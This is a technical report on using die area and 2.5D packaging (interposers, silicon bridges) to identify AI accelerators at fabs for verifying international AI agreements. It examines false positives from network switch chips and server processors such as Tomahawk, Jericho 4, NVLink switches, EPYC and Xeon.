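# Non-AI chips that share large dies and 2.5D packaging with AI accelerators

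## How die size and packaging can identify AI chips, and what counts as an error

An AI accelerator is a data-centre processor designed mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms, makes nearly all of the most advanced processor silicon used in AI accelerators.

AI accelerators differ from most other chips in die size and packaging. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a processed wafer, and in many accelerators its area is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The package is the housing that connects the silicon to a circuit board. In an accelerator, it usually holds the processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material with denser wiring between dies than an ordinary package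 substrate provides. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging.

Someone with access to the right factories could check chips for large dies and 2.5D packaging, so these features might help verify limits on AI. A die-size marker flags a chip as a possible AI accelerator if its die exceeds a set area. A US export rule for foundries already screens chips using an estimate based on die area. An interposer marker flags a chip if it uses 2.5D packaging. But network switch chips, server processors, large FPGAs (chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture), gaming graphics chips and image sensors can also have one or both features.

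### What the verification proposals ask of factories

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know how many accelerators exist and who holds them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Three include inspections of chip factories (fabs), and six include some form of production tracking. Very few companies can make these chips, so counting them at the source looks easier than searching for data centres afterwards.

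Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that inspectors use floor area and the number of lithography machines to bound how many chips a site could produce. Inspectors would also check a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for any governance mechanisms the agreement required. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes counting chips on the production line, then tracking the wafers, and later the dies, through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a technical body would monitor the production of memory and logic chips, followed by testing, packaging and assembly. None of these factory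 provisions sets a die area or uses packaging to identify a chip; those that mention packaging include it only as a production stage to monitor.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, called it an open question how an inspector would know which chips to count. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to discern from its outward characteristics, and they leave the definitions to an unwritten annex. Yet they also say that current AI chips are easy to tell from, for example, smartphone chips, by their large capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory placed beside the processor) and their specialised matrix-multiply units. These statements can both be true because they apply at different stages of production. HBM is visible in an open package, but a processor wafer has no HBM, and the matrix units lie under layers of metal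 wiring.

An inspector could ask for the design files instead. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that a fab makes only authorised designs, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also want checks during fabrication that the hardware is what the parties expect. But design files are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose design reviews plus tests on a few randomly selected chips, and think the work might need a small group of experts under strong information security. Measuring the outline of a die reveals very little by comparison, and it works even if the factory's paperwork is false. It is also cheap, unlike an older way of tracking chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's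 *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips.

### From exposure field to finished package

Production starts with a photomask, or reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit. The lithography machine projects a shrunken image of this pattern onto the wafer. On standard machines the usable pattern measures 104 by 132 mm, and the optics reduce it fourfold in each direction:

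(104 ÷ 4) × (132 ÷ 4) = 26 × 33 = 858 mm²

The reticle limit is the largest field a lithography machine can expose at once. The machine exposes one field after another until it has covered the wafer. A field can hold one large die or a block of small ones. A die larger than the field would need circuitry that runs unbroken across the seam between two exposures, which most manufacturers avoid. The limit depends on the machine. The newest extreme-ultraviolet machines, called high-NA, shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, so their field measures only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². If accelerator makers moved their critical layers to these machines, die size would need to be reassessed as a marker of AI chips.

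An inspector who could handle the masks would read the die's dimensions straight off them, but the finished wafer yields the same information with less intrusion. It is a disc 300 mm across, covered in a grid of identical rectangles with narrow saw lanes between them. The spacing of the lanes gives the length and width of the die. The number of whole dies on the wafer follows roughly from the area A and the wafer's diameter d:

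N ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term accounts for rectangular dies that would run off the wafer's round edge. For a die of 814 mm², the size of Nvidia's H100, the formula gives about 63 dies per wafer. This fits Epoch AI's description of wafers that yield dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how much chip-making capacity AI uses.

An inspector cannot determine the manufacturing process from the outline and has to know which production line the wafer came from. Marketing names can be misleading. For example, Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B200 and B300 are marketed as 4 nm products but belong to TSMC's 5 nm family. Both chips still count as leading-edge, meaning the 5 nm class or newer.

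Electrical testing and dicing (sawing the wafer into dies) take about one to four weeks. During the wafer test, the factory usually burns an identifier into each die. nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and that an inspector can read it later through test pins without opening the package. Like a serial number, it helps trace a chip once someone has decided that the chip matters, but it doesn't describe what the chip does.

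Each HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the neighbouring processor, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), and neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can carry wiring that dense. TSMC provides this wiring with CoWoS, a family of 2.5D packaging that comes in three types. CoWoS-S uses a silicon interposer, CoWoS-R uses an organic one, and CoWoS-L uses an organic one with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring must be densest. Other companies use bridges without a full interposer. Intel's EMIB embeds them in the package substrate, and AMD's EFB places them above it. If interposers are used as a marker of AI chips, the marker must also cover bridge packaging, or manufacturers could avoid it by changing assembly methods.

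Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing take around eight weeks. For part of that time, an observer can see how many dies sit side by side, how large each one is and how many memory stacks surround them. The observer can also see the silicon interposer, which is another large piece of silicon. An interposer that carries an 814 mm² processor and six memory stacks of about 120 mm² each must cover more than 1,500 mm², well beyond a single exposure field. Manufacturers can print it by joining exposures because its wiring is comparatively coarse. A die-size marker that doesn't exclude interposers would flag it, even though an ordinary interposer contains no transistors.

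Once the package is complete, a metal lid or a layer of moulding often hides the dies. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* gives the outside dimensions of AMD's accelerator as 76.8 by 72.0 mm, or about 5,500 mm². An inspector couldn't work out the size of any one die from those figures, and would need an X-ray machine or permission to take a sample apart.

So the two markers appear at different sites and in different weeks. Die area is easiest to measure at the fab, before anyone attaches memory, while 2.5D packaging becomes visible at a packaging plant that may belong to another company. Shavit worried that packaging sites were less concentrated than fabs. That is true of ordinary packaging, where many firms (known as OSATs) package and test other companies' chips, but much less true of the kind that accelerators need. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current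 alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

### Why dies approach the limit, and why yield pushes them back

Accelerators perform many simple operations in parallel, and their arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. Wires within a single die are short and plentiful. A signal that leaves the die travels further, uses more energy and needs a connection at the edge, where space is limited. Patel and colleagues call this edge the shoreline. HBM has to sit directly against it, and in practice only two of the four sides are free for memory, because the connections that leave the package take up the other two. An HBM stack is about 11 mm wide, so a 33 mm side has room for three, and two sides have room for six, the number of memory positions on the H100. A smaller die would have had fewer arithmetic units and less memory bandwidth.

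Defects push the other way. The simplest model of yield, the share of dies that work, assumes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random. With D flaws per unit of area, a die of area A works with probability

Y = e^(−AD)

If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number chosen for illustration rather than a factory figure, 44% of 814 mm² dies work, compared with 89% of 115 mm² dies. Using the formula for dies per wafer, one wafer then gives 28 working large dies or about 490 working small ones. The small dies would make 61 sets of eight, each with more silicon than one large die. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Practical Approach To DFT For Large SoCs And AI Architectures* gives higher potential yield as a reason for splitting a large die into chiplets, dies designed to work with others in the same package.

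The real gap between large dies and chiplets is narrower, because designers include spare circuitry in large dies and switch off the parts that fail. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, for example, and the version for large servers ships with 132 of them active. Splitting a chip also has drawbacks. Chiplets use area and power to exchange data, and a packaging failure can ruin good dies along with the memory attached to them. Companies have therefore made different choices about whether to split their chips, which makes their products harder to recognise by die size.

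### Current accelerators against a 600 mm² test

A die-size marker needs a threshold somewhat below the physical maximum. From here on, a near-reticle die is one of at least 600 mm², about 70% of the reticle limit. The table applies this threshold to the largest processor or input/output (I/O) die in each package and ignores interposers. It includes the H100, from 2022, for historical context. The AMD areas are approximate.

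| Accelerator | Dies, not counting memory | Largest die | 2.5D packaging | 600 mm² test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 814 mm² | CoWoS-S | Passes |
| Nvidia B200, B300 | 2 | Near the reticle limit; exact area unpublished | CoWoS-L | Passes |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 large, plus smaller I/O dies | Near the reticle limit; exact area unpublished | CoWoS-L | Passes |
| AMD MI300X | 8 GPU chiplets on 4 I/O dies | 370 mm² (I/O); GPU chiplets 115 mm² | CoWoS-S | Fails |
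| AMD MI355X | 8 GPU chiplets on 2 I/O dies | Unpublished; I/O die perhaps 700 mm² or more | CoWoS-S | Probably passes |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2 compute dies | Unpublished | CoWoS | Unknown |
| Amazon Trainium2, Trainium3 | 2 compute dies | Unpublished | CoWoS | Unknown |

Nvidia's products pass easily. The B200 passes even though it is made of chiplets, because each of its two dies is close to the reticle limit. Nvidia placed them side by side to get more silicon than one exposure field allows.

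A rule based on the size of individual dies would clearly miss AMD's MI300X. TechInsights describes up to eight GPU chiplets stacked on four I/O dies, all on an interposer with eight stacks of HBM. These dies total about 2,400 mm², almost three times the H100's die area, but none reaches 600 mm². An inspector at the fab would see wafers of 115 mm² dies, about the size of a phone processor. A rule based on the total die area in a package would flag the MI300X, but it would work only after assembly.

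The MI355X entry is an inference. AMD replaced the four I/O dies with two, and if those two have roughly the same total area as the four, each measures over 700 mm². The product would then meet the die-size criterion because of a die that does none of the AI arithmetic and is made on an older process. A marker that counted only dies from leading-edge wafers would miss the product.

An AI chip can also fall below the threshold without using chiplets. Google gave the area of its TPU v4, an older accelerator with a single processor die, as less than 600 mm². Google's current chip and Amazon's could be above or below the threshold.

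The packaging column varies far less. Patel and colleagues report that all leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM, and current HBM requires 2.5D packaging. Using an interposer as the marker would flag every product in the table, including the MI300X.

### False positives, false negatives and precision

A false positive is a chip that a marker flags even though it is not an AI accelerator. A false negative is an AI accelerator that the marker does not flag, such as the MI300X under the 600 mm² test. Precision is the share of flagged chips that are AI accelerators.

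Suppose the world's factories ship 1,000 accelerators in a month, of which 900 contain a near-reticle die and 100 consist of small chiplets. A die-size marker flags the 900 and misses the 100, which are false negatives. If the factories also ship 30 large FPGAs for radio telescopes, each with a die above the threshold, the marker flags 930 chips and its precision is 900 ÷ 930, or 97%. If they ship 1,500 gaming graphics chips with dies just as large instead of the FPGAs, precision falls to 900 ÷ 2,400, or 38%.

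Errors should be measured by volume, because both versions wrongly flag exactly one product and a list of those products would make them look equally bad. The two markers, die size and packaging, also start with different shares of non-AI production to exclude. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Much of the remaining logic production, however, goes into dies far too small to flag.

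A marker can also have high precision and still miss most accelerators. If most designers in the example switched to small chiplets, only 90 of the 1,000 accelerators might still have a near-reticle die. If three telescope chips also shipped that month, precision would stay at 97%, but the marker would miss 910 accelerators.

False positives vary in how harmful they are and how easy they are to clear up. Some flagged products, such as a very large image sensor for astronomy, have no connection with AI. An inspector could rule these out by looking at the die or asking who ordered it.

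A network switch chip bought for an AI data centre is an AI-cluster support chip, a class that covers switches, processors and other non-accelerator parts sold largely for AI data centres. It counts as a false positive because it does not train or run models. It is a harder case because its sales rise and fall with those of accelerators, so the error grows with the number of accelerators the inspector is trying to count. Including these chips might help an inspector who is tracking the growth of AI data centres, but one who needs an exact number of accelerators would have to subtract them.

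Makers sell some AI-capable chips for other purposes, especially gaming. Whether flagging one of these chips is an error depends on the definition of an AI chip. If an AI accelerator is a data-centre processor designed mainly for AI, a flagged gaming chip is a false positive. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis and leave their potential for violations to further research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a broader definition, which may include hardware that its makers did not intend for AI but that users can repurpose effectively. According to its notes, no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. The draft relies instead on the combined computing power of a group of chips, and requires monitoring for any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Under those terms, a gaming chip in a home computer would not need monitoring, but several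 hundred of the same chip wired together could. Examining the die at the factory would not show which way the chip will be used.

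## Network switch and router chips

A network switch passes data between the computers connected to it. The data travels in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address in a header. The switch chip looks up the address in a table and sends the packet out through the right port. A router chip does similar work across larger networks, usually with bigger tables and more memory for packets that have to wait.

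Nvidia's figures suggest that one recent switch chip is as big as an accelerator die. Switch chips that large would cause false positives for a die-size marker. Broadcom, which leads the market for switch chips sold to equipment makers, doesn't publish die areas, but one of its product managers has said that a leading chip was not at the reticle limit.

### What takes up the space on a switch die

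*Tomahawk 4 Switch First to 25.6Tbps* (Wheeler, 2019) describes the parts of a Broadcom switch chip. Pipelines process packet headers, and a shared memory (the buffer) holds packets while they wait for a busy port. Data enters and leaves through 64 port blocks, which designers generally place near the edge of the die. Each block contains eight serdes, circuits that convert the chip's internal data into a fast serial signal and back.

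All of these parts tend to grow with bandwidth. Tomahawk 4 handles 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), twice as much as Tomahawk 3, and has twice as many serdes and pipelines. Each pipeline usually needs its own copy of the address tables, so the tables take twice the area without holding more addresses. Die area also limits the buffer, which grew from 64 MB to about 114 MB, according to the reference page *Broadcom Tomahawk 4 (BCM56990 Series)*. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports that Broadcom stopped at 256 ports to keep the chip to a manageable size.

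Customers want the larger chip because it replaces six smaller ones. An engineer building a 25.6 Tb/s switch from 12.8 Tb/s chips would start with four chips, each using half its bandwidth for outside ports:

4 × 6.4 = 25.6 Tb/s

The other halves also total 25.6 Tb/s, so connecting them takes two more 12.8 Tb/s chips. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the Tomahawk line, told The Next Platform that using one chip instead of six cuts the switch's cost and power by 75%.

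This gives Broadcom a strong reason to keep doubling the bandwidth of its switch chips. *High Performance Ethernet Solutions for HPC/AI Clusters* (Kalkunte, 2025) shows the bandwidth of its fastest chip rising from 0.64 Tb/s in 2010 to 51.2 Tb/s in 2022. Tomahawk 6 doubled that to 102.4 Tb/s in 2025. Smaller transistors made room for much of this growth, as Broadcom moved from a 28 nm process for the first Tomahawk to 3 nm for the sixth.

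### Measured and estimated die areas

Nvidia has published die areas for two generations of its NVLink switch, which lets accelerators in the same server or rack exchange data directly. The version that works with the H100 measures 294 mm² and has 25.1 billion transistors. The next version, for the B200's generation, measures over 800 mm², about the size of the H100 die (Tirumala and Wong, 2024, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*). In two years, the switch went from less than half the 600 mm² threshold to well above it, so an inspector couldn't rely for long on a list of switches known to be small.

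NVLink switches have fewer transistors per mm² than the accelerators they connect. Converge Digest reports that the newer switch has 50 billion transistors, or at most 62 million per mm². The B200 has up to 130 million per mm², about twice as many. The older switch was much closer to its accelerator, with 85 million per mm² against 98 million for the H100. Faster links may explain why the gap widened, because serdes shrink less well than ordinary logic.

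The densities allow a rough estimate for Tomahawk 4, a single 7 nm die with over 31 billion transistors (a count that also matters under the US foundry rule). The Next Platform suspected that it was close to the reticle limit. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from the same 7 nm generation at TSMC, has about 65 million transistors per mm². If Tomahawk 4 reaches 87% of that density, as the older NVLink switch did relative to the H100, its area in mm² is

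31,000 million ÷ (65 million × 0.87) ≈ 550

At half the A100's density, it would need about 950 mm², more than a single exposure can print. The real area is therefore probably between 550 and 858 mm², so the chip may or may not pass the 600 mm² test. A marker that covered only leading-edge wafers would exclude the chip anyway, because 7 nm is too old to count as leading-edge.

The evidence on die size is more direct for Tomahawk 5, a single 5 nm die. In Gazettabyte's *Broadcom samples the first 51.2-terabit switch chip*, Del Vecchio describes it as "not reticule-limited" and says the newer process helped. This suggests that not every top switch chip is as large as a die can be. But the die could still be 700 mm², which a 600 mm² marker would flag. TechInsights sells an analysis of the die's floorplan, *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process*, from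 which a verification body could probably get the die size without Broadcom's help.

Broadcom moved from a single die to several with Tomahawk 6. Gazettabyte reports that a core die handles packet processing and traffic management, while separate chiplets hold the serdes. One version has 512 links at 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and the other has 1,024 at 100 Gb/s, but both use the same core die. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* says that the 512-link version has four serdes chiplets and that all the dies use a 3 nm process. Moving the serdes to chiplets freed space on the core die, but Broadcom may have used that space for more packet processing, so the core die isn't necessarily small.

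Nvidia also makes Ethernet switches, under the Spectrum name. Wheeler's *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch* reports that Spectrum-4 has 100 billion transistors and uses the same TSMC process as the H100. At the H100's density, those transistors would cover about 1,020 mm². A single die within the reticle limit would need at least 117 million transistors per mm², which would be surprisingly dense for a switch, so Spectrum-4 probably has several dies. Nvidia's newer Spectrum-X design with built-in optics certainly does. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Commercializes Silicon Photonics with InfiniBand and Ethernet Switches* (2025) describes it as a central packet-processing die surrounded by eight serdes chiplets. The same article describes Quantum-X, Nvidia's switch for InfiniBand networks, a rival to Ethernet, as a single switch die with six optical modules.

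Cisco's Silicon One and Marvell's Teralynx should count as unknown for both die size and 2.5D packaging until someone measures them. The Next Platform writes that every 51.2 Tb/s chip except Tomahawk 5 used chiplets, and Kalkunte, a Broadcom vice president, calls Tomahawk 5 the only single-die switch of that speed on the market. Taken literally, these claims would make the Cisco and Marvell chips multi-die products, but they come partly from a vendor describing its competitors. Neither claim includes die areas or specifies whether the chiplets sit on an interposer.

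### Which switches use an interposer

A single die with its own serdes has little need for an interposer, because its fast signals go to the circuit board or to optics rather than to a neighbouring die. Broadcom's Ramon 3, which forwards traffic between the company's Jericho router chips, is an example. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM88920 StrataDNX™ Ramon3 51.2Tb/s Fabric Element BGA Exploratory Packaging Report* describes an ordinary organic substrate with over 9,000 connections and a die that covers very little of the package. The package is large partly because it has so many connections.

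Tomahawk 5 is probably on an ordinary substrate too. According to Gazettabyte's article on the chip, splitting it into a die and chiplets would have required an interposer and added cost. Tomahawk 6 does use chiplets, but that doesn't establish that it has an interposer, since some server processors join chiplets on ordinary substrates. Del Vecchio has said that no package on the market was close to the size Broadcom needed, without saying how the dies connect. ServeTheHome's *The Massive Size of Broadcom Tomahawk 6 102.4T Switch Chips* shows the chiplets clearly in photographs of both versions. The 1,024-link package is much larger because it has more connections to bring out.

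Co-packaged optics make it harder to tell whether a switch chip uses 2.5D packaging. In this design, small modules beside the switch die convert electrical signals to light, which shortens the electrical path. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) describes Broadcom's Bailly, which combines Tomahawk 5 with eight optical modules of 6.4 Tb/s each. Sun writes in *NVIDIA CPO* that the optical modules of Nvidia's Quantum-X sit on the package's interposer, and a package diagram from Nvidia (2025) also labels an interposer. But Nvidia says that the modules plug into sockets. Engineers sometimes call the connector layer under a socket an "interposer", and its wiring is far coarser than HBM needs. A rule that covered chips with interposers but set no minimum wiring density could flag Quantum-X merely because one of its parts is called an interposer.

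### Jericho 4, a router chip with high-bandwidth memory

Jericho 4 resembles an accelerator more closely than any Tomahawk does. Broadcom announced the chip in August 2025 and designed it to link AI data centres 100 km or more apart. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* describes a 3 nm chip made of several dies, with HBM to hold waiting packets. A marker that covers both interposers and silicon bridges would flag Jericho 4 because it uses HBM.

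The memory is there because of the distance. Hertz (2025), in *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing*, quotes a Broadcom manager who explains that the protocol AI clusters use for these transfers works only if the network drops no packets. When a receiving router runs short of space, it has to tell the sender to pause. Light takes about half a millisecond to cover 100 km of fibre, so data keeps arriving for about a millisecond after the request goes out. At 3.2 Tb/s, the speed of one Jericho 4 port, the router must find room for

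3.2 Tb/s × 0.001 s = 3.2 gigabits, or 400 MB

The 400 MB needed for a single port is more than three times Tomahawk 4's entire buffer. A chip with eight such ports would need 3.2 GB, far more than designers can fit on a processor die.

An inspector at the packaging plant would see Broadcom's Jericho 4 as a leading-edge multi-die chip with HBM and dense wiring, bound for an AI data centre. The amount of memory is the best clue that it isn't an accelerator. Broadcom hasn't said how much HBM Jericho 4 carries, but Jericho 2, which went into production in 2019, had 8 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100 accelerator. A rule that flagged any chip with HBM would catch both kinds, but one based on HBM capacity could probably separate them.

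Jericho 4 volumes should also be small. The largest network Broadcom describes has 36,000 ports of 3.2 Tb/s each and needs 4,500 chips. If it connected a million accelerators, as Broadcom intends, there would be fewer than five Jericho chips per thousand accelerators.

| Chip | Process | Processor or I/O dies | Largest die | 2.5D packaging | 600 mm² test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVLink switch, H100 generation | 5 nm class | 1 | 294 mm² | Probably not | Fails |
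| Nvidia NVLink switch, B200 generation | 5 nm class | 1 | Over 800 mm² | Probably not | Passes |
| Nvidia Spectrum-4 | 5 nm class | Probably several | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 | 7 nm | 1 | Roughly 550 to 858 mm² (estimate) | Probably not | Unknown |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 5 nm | 1 | Unpublished; below the reticle limit | Probably not | Unknown |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 3 nm | Core die plus link chiplets | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
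| Broadcom Jericho 4 | 3 nm | Several | Unpublished | Yes, inferred from HBM | Unknown |

### Telling a switch from an accelerator

The most useful difference between switch chips and AI accelerators is how much of the chip goes to external links. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink4 NVSwitch at Hot Chips 34* reports that link circuits take up around half of the H100-generation NVLink switch. Nvidia's image of the die shows the blocks that move data between ports in the centre, with 64 serial lanes along the top edge and 64 along the bottom. On an accelerator such as the H100, memory connections take up two sides, and repeated arithmetic blocks fill much of the interior.

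The newer NVLink switch has about eight times as much NVLink bandwidth per square millimetre of silicon as the B200 GPUs it connects. The switch carries 7.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) through a die of just over 800 mm², while each B200 has 1.8 TB/s and at least 1,600 mm² of silicon.

To see any of this, an inspector would need the design files or a laboratory image of a sample with its metal layers removed. One sample could cover a whole product line if the inspector could confirm the other wafers carried the same design.

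Tomahawk 6 is harder to check because its serdes are on separate chiplets, so an inspector wouldn't find rows of them on the core wafer. The core die connects to its neighbours through short die-to-die links, as does the processor die of an accelerator with separate I/O chiplets. At the packaging plant, an inspector could recognise the product by its serdes chiplets and lack of HBM. Checking for HBM wouldn't help identify Jericho 4, which uses HBM as accelerators do.

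Optical modules are easy to spot in an open package. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-packaged optics are in production, so more switches will have them. The modules would stop being a useful sign of a switch if accelerator makers started to put optics in their own packages.

### Whether a switch for an AI cluster counts as a false positive

A switch is a false positive because it is a support chip for AI clusters, although the NVLink switch does some of the arithmetic of training. During training, each accelerator calculates its own corrections to the model, and these must be added together. The switch can add them as they pass through, so the accelerators don't have to send the same data back and forth. Tirumala and Wong put the switch's capacity at 3.6 trillion operations per second, compared with 20,000 trillion for the B200. The B200 figure is for very low-precision numbers,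 but at equal precision the gap would still be several hundredfold.

Tomahawk 5 is another reason to count switches as a classification error. Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte that Broadcom expected general data centres to be its main market. The chip was already shipping when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and demand moved towards AI. Kalkunte now describes it as widely deployed in the largest accelerator clusters. Broadcom didn't have to change the die for this use, so an inspector could not have determined by measuring it which chips would end up in AI clusters.

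The case for counting switches anyway, as a guide to the growth of AI computing, is most convincing for NVLink switches, which have little use without Nvidia's accelerators. In a rack of 72 B200-generation accelerators, each accelerator has 18 links and each switch has 72 ports:

72 × 18 ÷ 72 = 18 switches

An inspector could use this ratio to check a company's declarations. 18,000 of these switches would normally serve 72,000 accelerators, so if a company declared that many switches but only 40,000 accelerators, the inspector would want to know what the extra switches were for. The check matters because a company could try to hide accelerator wafers by labeling them as switch wafers. The switch and the H100 have dies of about the same size, made on the same process family.

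But an inspector who mistook the switches for accelerators would count 90 accelerators in the rack instead of 72. A marker applied to finished packages would flag all 90, so its precision would be 80%, even before counting any other large chips. Applied to wafers, it would flag 144 accelerator dies and 18 switch dies, for a precision of 89%. The ratio of switches to accelerators also changes between generations. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators have 36 links each while the switch still has 72 ports, so 72 accelerators need 36 switches. If the new switch die is also above 600 mm², precision for finished packages falls to 67%.

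The number of Ethernet switches is much less closely tied to the number of accelerators. The Next Platform describes a Tomahawk 6 network that gives each of 131,072 accelerators one 200 Gb/s link. Each switch in the first layer uses 256 ports for accelerators and 256 for links to the second layer. The network needs 512 switches in the first layer and 256 in the second, for a total of 768. Tomahawk 5 has half as many ports at that speed and needs a third layer, which raises the total to 2,560. Giving each accelerator 800 Gb/s takes four such networks in parallel, and 1.6 Tb/s takes eight.

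| Bandwidth per accelerator | Tomahawk 6 chips for 131,072 accelerators | Tomahawk 5 chips for 131,072 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gb/s | 768 | 2,560 |
| 800 Gb/s | 3,072 | 10,240 |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 6,144 | 20,480 |

A hundred accelerators could therefore need anywhere from 0.6 to 16 switches. A company that upgraded from Tomahawk 5 to Tomahawk 6 could buy fewer switches while adding accelerators. An inspector would do better to record Ethernet switches separately and use them only as weak evidence of how many accelerators a company has.

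## Server processors

A server processor runs the general software of a data centre, such as databases, websites and the programs that feed data to accelerators. It contains many cores, each running its own stream of instructions, and cloud companies generally want as many cores as possible in one package. The main product lines are AMD's EPYC and Intel's Xeon. Nvidia now also makes server processors, designed to work beside its accelerators.

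The ordinary EPYC processors that AMD sold before 2026 had neither large dies nor 2.5D packaging. In May 2026, AMD began volume production of Venice, an EPYC with 2.5D packaging. Nvidia's Vera, launched in March 2026, has both an interposer and a die near the reticle limit.

### A few large dies or many small ones

A designer can put a server processor's cores on one large die, on a few large dies joined together, or on many small compute dies connected to an I/O die. The I/O die holds the memory controllers and the links to the rest of the server. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* compares current products. An EPYC can have 16 compute dies around its I/O die, while a Xeon has up to three compute dies plus separate I/O dies. Vera has all 88 cores on one die.

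Small dies have higher yields and let AMD build a wide range of products from very few designs. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) describes a line-up of processors with 8 to 256 cores. One 16-core model appears to use four 12-core dies with only four cores active on each, which gives a few fast cores the cache of all four dies. AMD can also make the I/O die on an older, cheaper process.

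The drawback is that when a core needs data from another compute die, it has to fetch it across the package, usually through the I/O die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed* reports that Nvidia calls the resulting delays and lost memory bandwidth a "chiplet tax". Nvidia is criticising its competitors' designs, but these problems are real, and they're one reason large dies are still used in this market despite their lower yield.

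### Why earlier EPYC processors escaped both markers

Wccftech lists AMD's standard compute dies at 71 to 83 mm² for the four generations before Venice, smaller than many phone processors. The I/O die was the largest in the package, at about 400 mm² in recent models. According to Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026), AMD ran the wires between these dies through the ordinary organic substrate from the Rome generation (2019) until Venice. The processors before Venice therefore had no die above 600 mm² and no 2.5D packaging.

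The package still held a lot of silicon. With 16 compute dies of 71 mm², the total is

(16 × 71) + 400 ≈ 1,540 mm²

The dies in this EPYC total 1,540 mm², nearly twice the area of the H100's processor die. A rule based on total die area would need a threshold above 1,540 mm² to exclude this EPYC, which would also exclude the H100.

### Intel's large dies and EMIB

Intel used to put all of a Xeon's cores on one die. According to jentrialgo's *CPUs are back (acording to Semianalysis)*, the Sapphire Rapids generation reached 60 cores by dividing them among four dies, and Emerald Rapids followed in 2023 with 66 cores on two larger dies. Both generations connect their dies with EMIB, a small silicon bridge set into a cavity in the package substrate under the place where two dies meet. Fine wires in the bridge carry signals between the dies, while most other connections run straight down through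 the substrate.

Power delivery is a weak point of this arrangement because the bridge sits where power connections would otherwise go. According to SemiAnalysis, current has to spread sideways to reach the parts of a die above an ordinary EMIB bridge. Intel's newer EMIB-T shortens the path with vertical connections through the bridge. Intel presented EMIB-T mainly as a way to attach the coming HBM4E memory, so EMIB lines that package Xeons could also package accelerators.

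Intel doesn't usually publish Xeon die areas, so the sizes here are outside estimates. Sapphire Rapids has four dies of about 400 mm² each, below the 600 mm² threshold. Each Emerald Rapids die is about 760 mm², well above the threshold, but a marker restricted to leading-edge wafers would exclude it because its process is closer to TSMC's 7 nm class. The compute dies in the version of Xeon 6 with high-performance cores use a process recent enough to count as leading-edge, but their area is so close to 600 mm² that a proper measurement is needed to tell whether they pass.

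Intel moved towards smaller dies with its Xeon 6+. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* (2026) reports that the 288-core processor uses Foveros Direct to bond dies directly on top of one another. Intel also joins these stacks side by side with EMIB bridges, so a marker that covers bridges would flag the processor, even though stacking alone isn't 2.5D packaging.

Some server processors still have one large die and no bridge. IBM's Telum II, used in its current mainframes, measures 600 mm² on Samsung's 5 nm process. It just meets the die-size threshold of at least 600 mm², and a threshold of 610 mm² would exclude it. Mainframes sell in small numbers compared with ordinary servers, so excluding it would have little effect on precision.

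### Venice and its bridges

AMD (2026) announced on 21 May that it was ramping up production of Venice on TSMC's 2 nm process in Taiwan, with plans to make it in Arizona later. The largest version has eight compute dies with 32 cores each. Chips and Cheese measured a sample with its lid removed and found that each compute die was about 165 mm² and each of the two I/O dies was about 353 mm². Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Venice “Zen 6C” CPU Die Size Analyzed*, gives a slightly larger size for the I/O dies, over 375 mm² each. Both figures are well below 600 mm², so Venice fails the size test.

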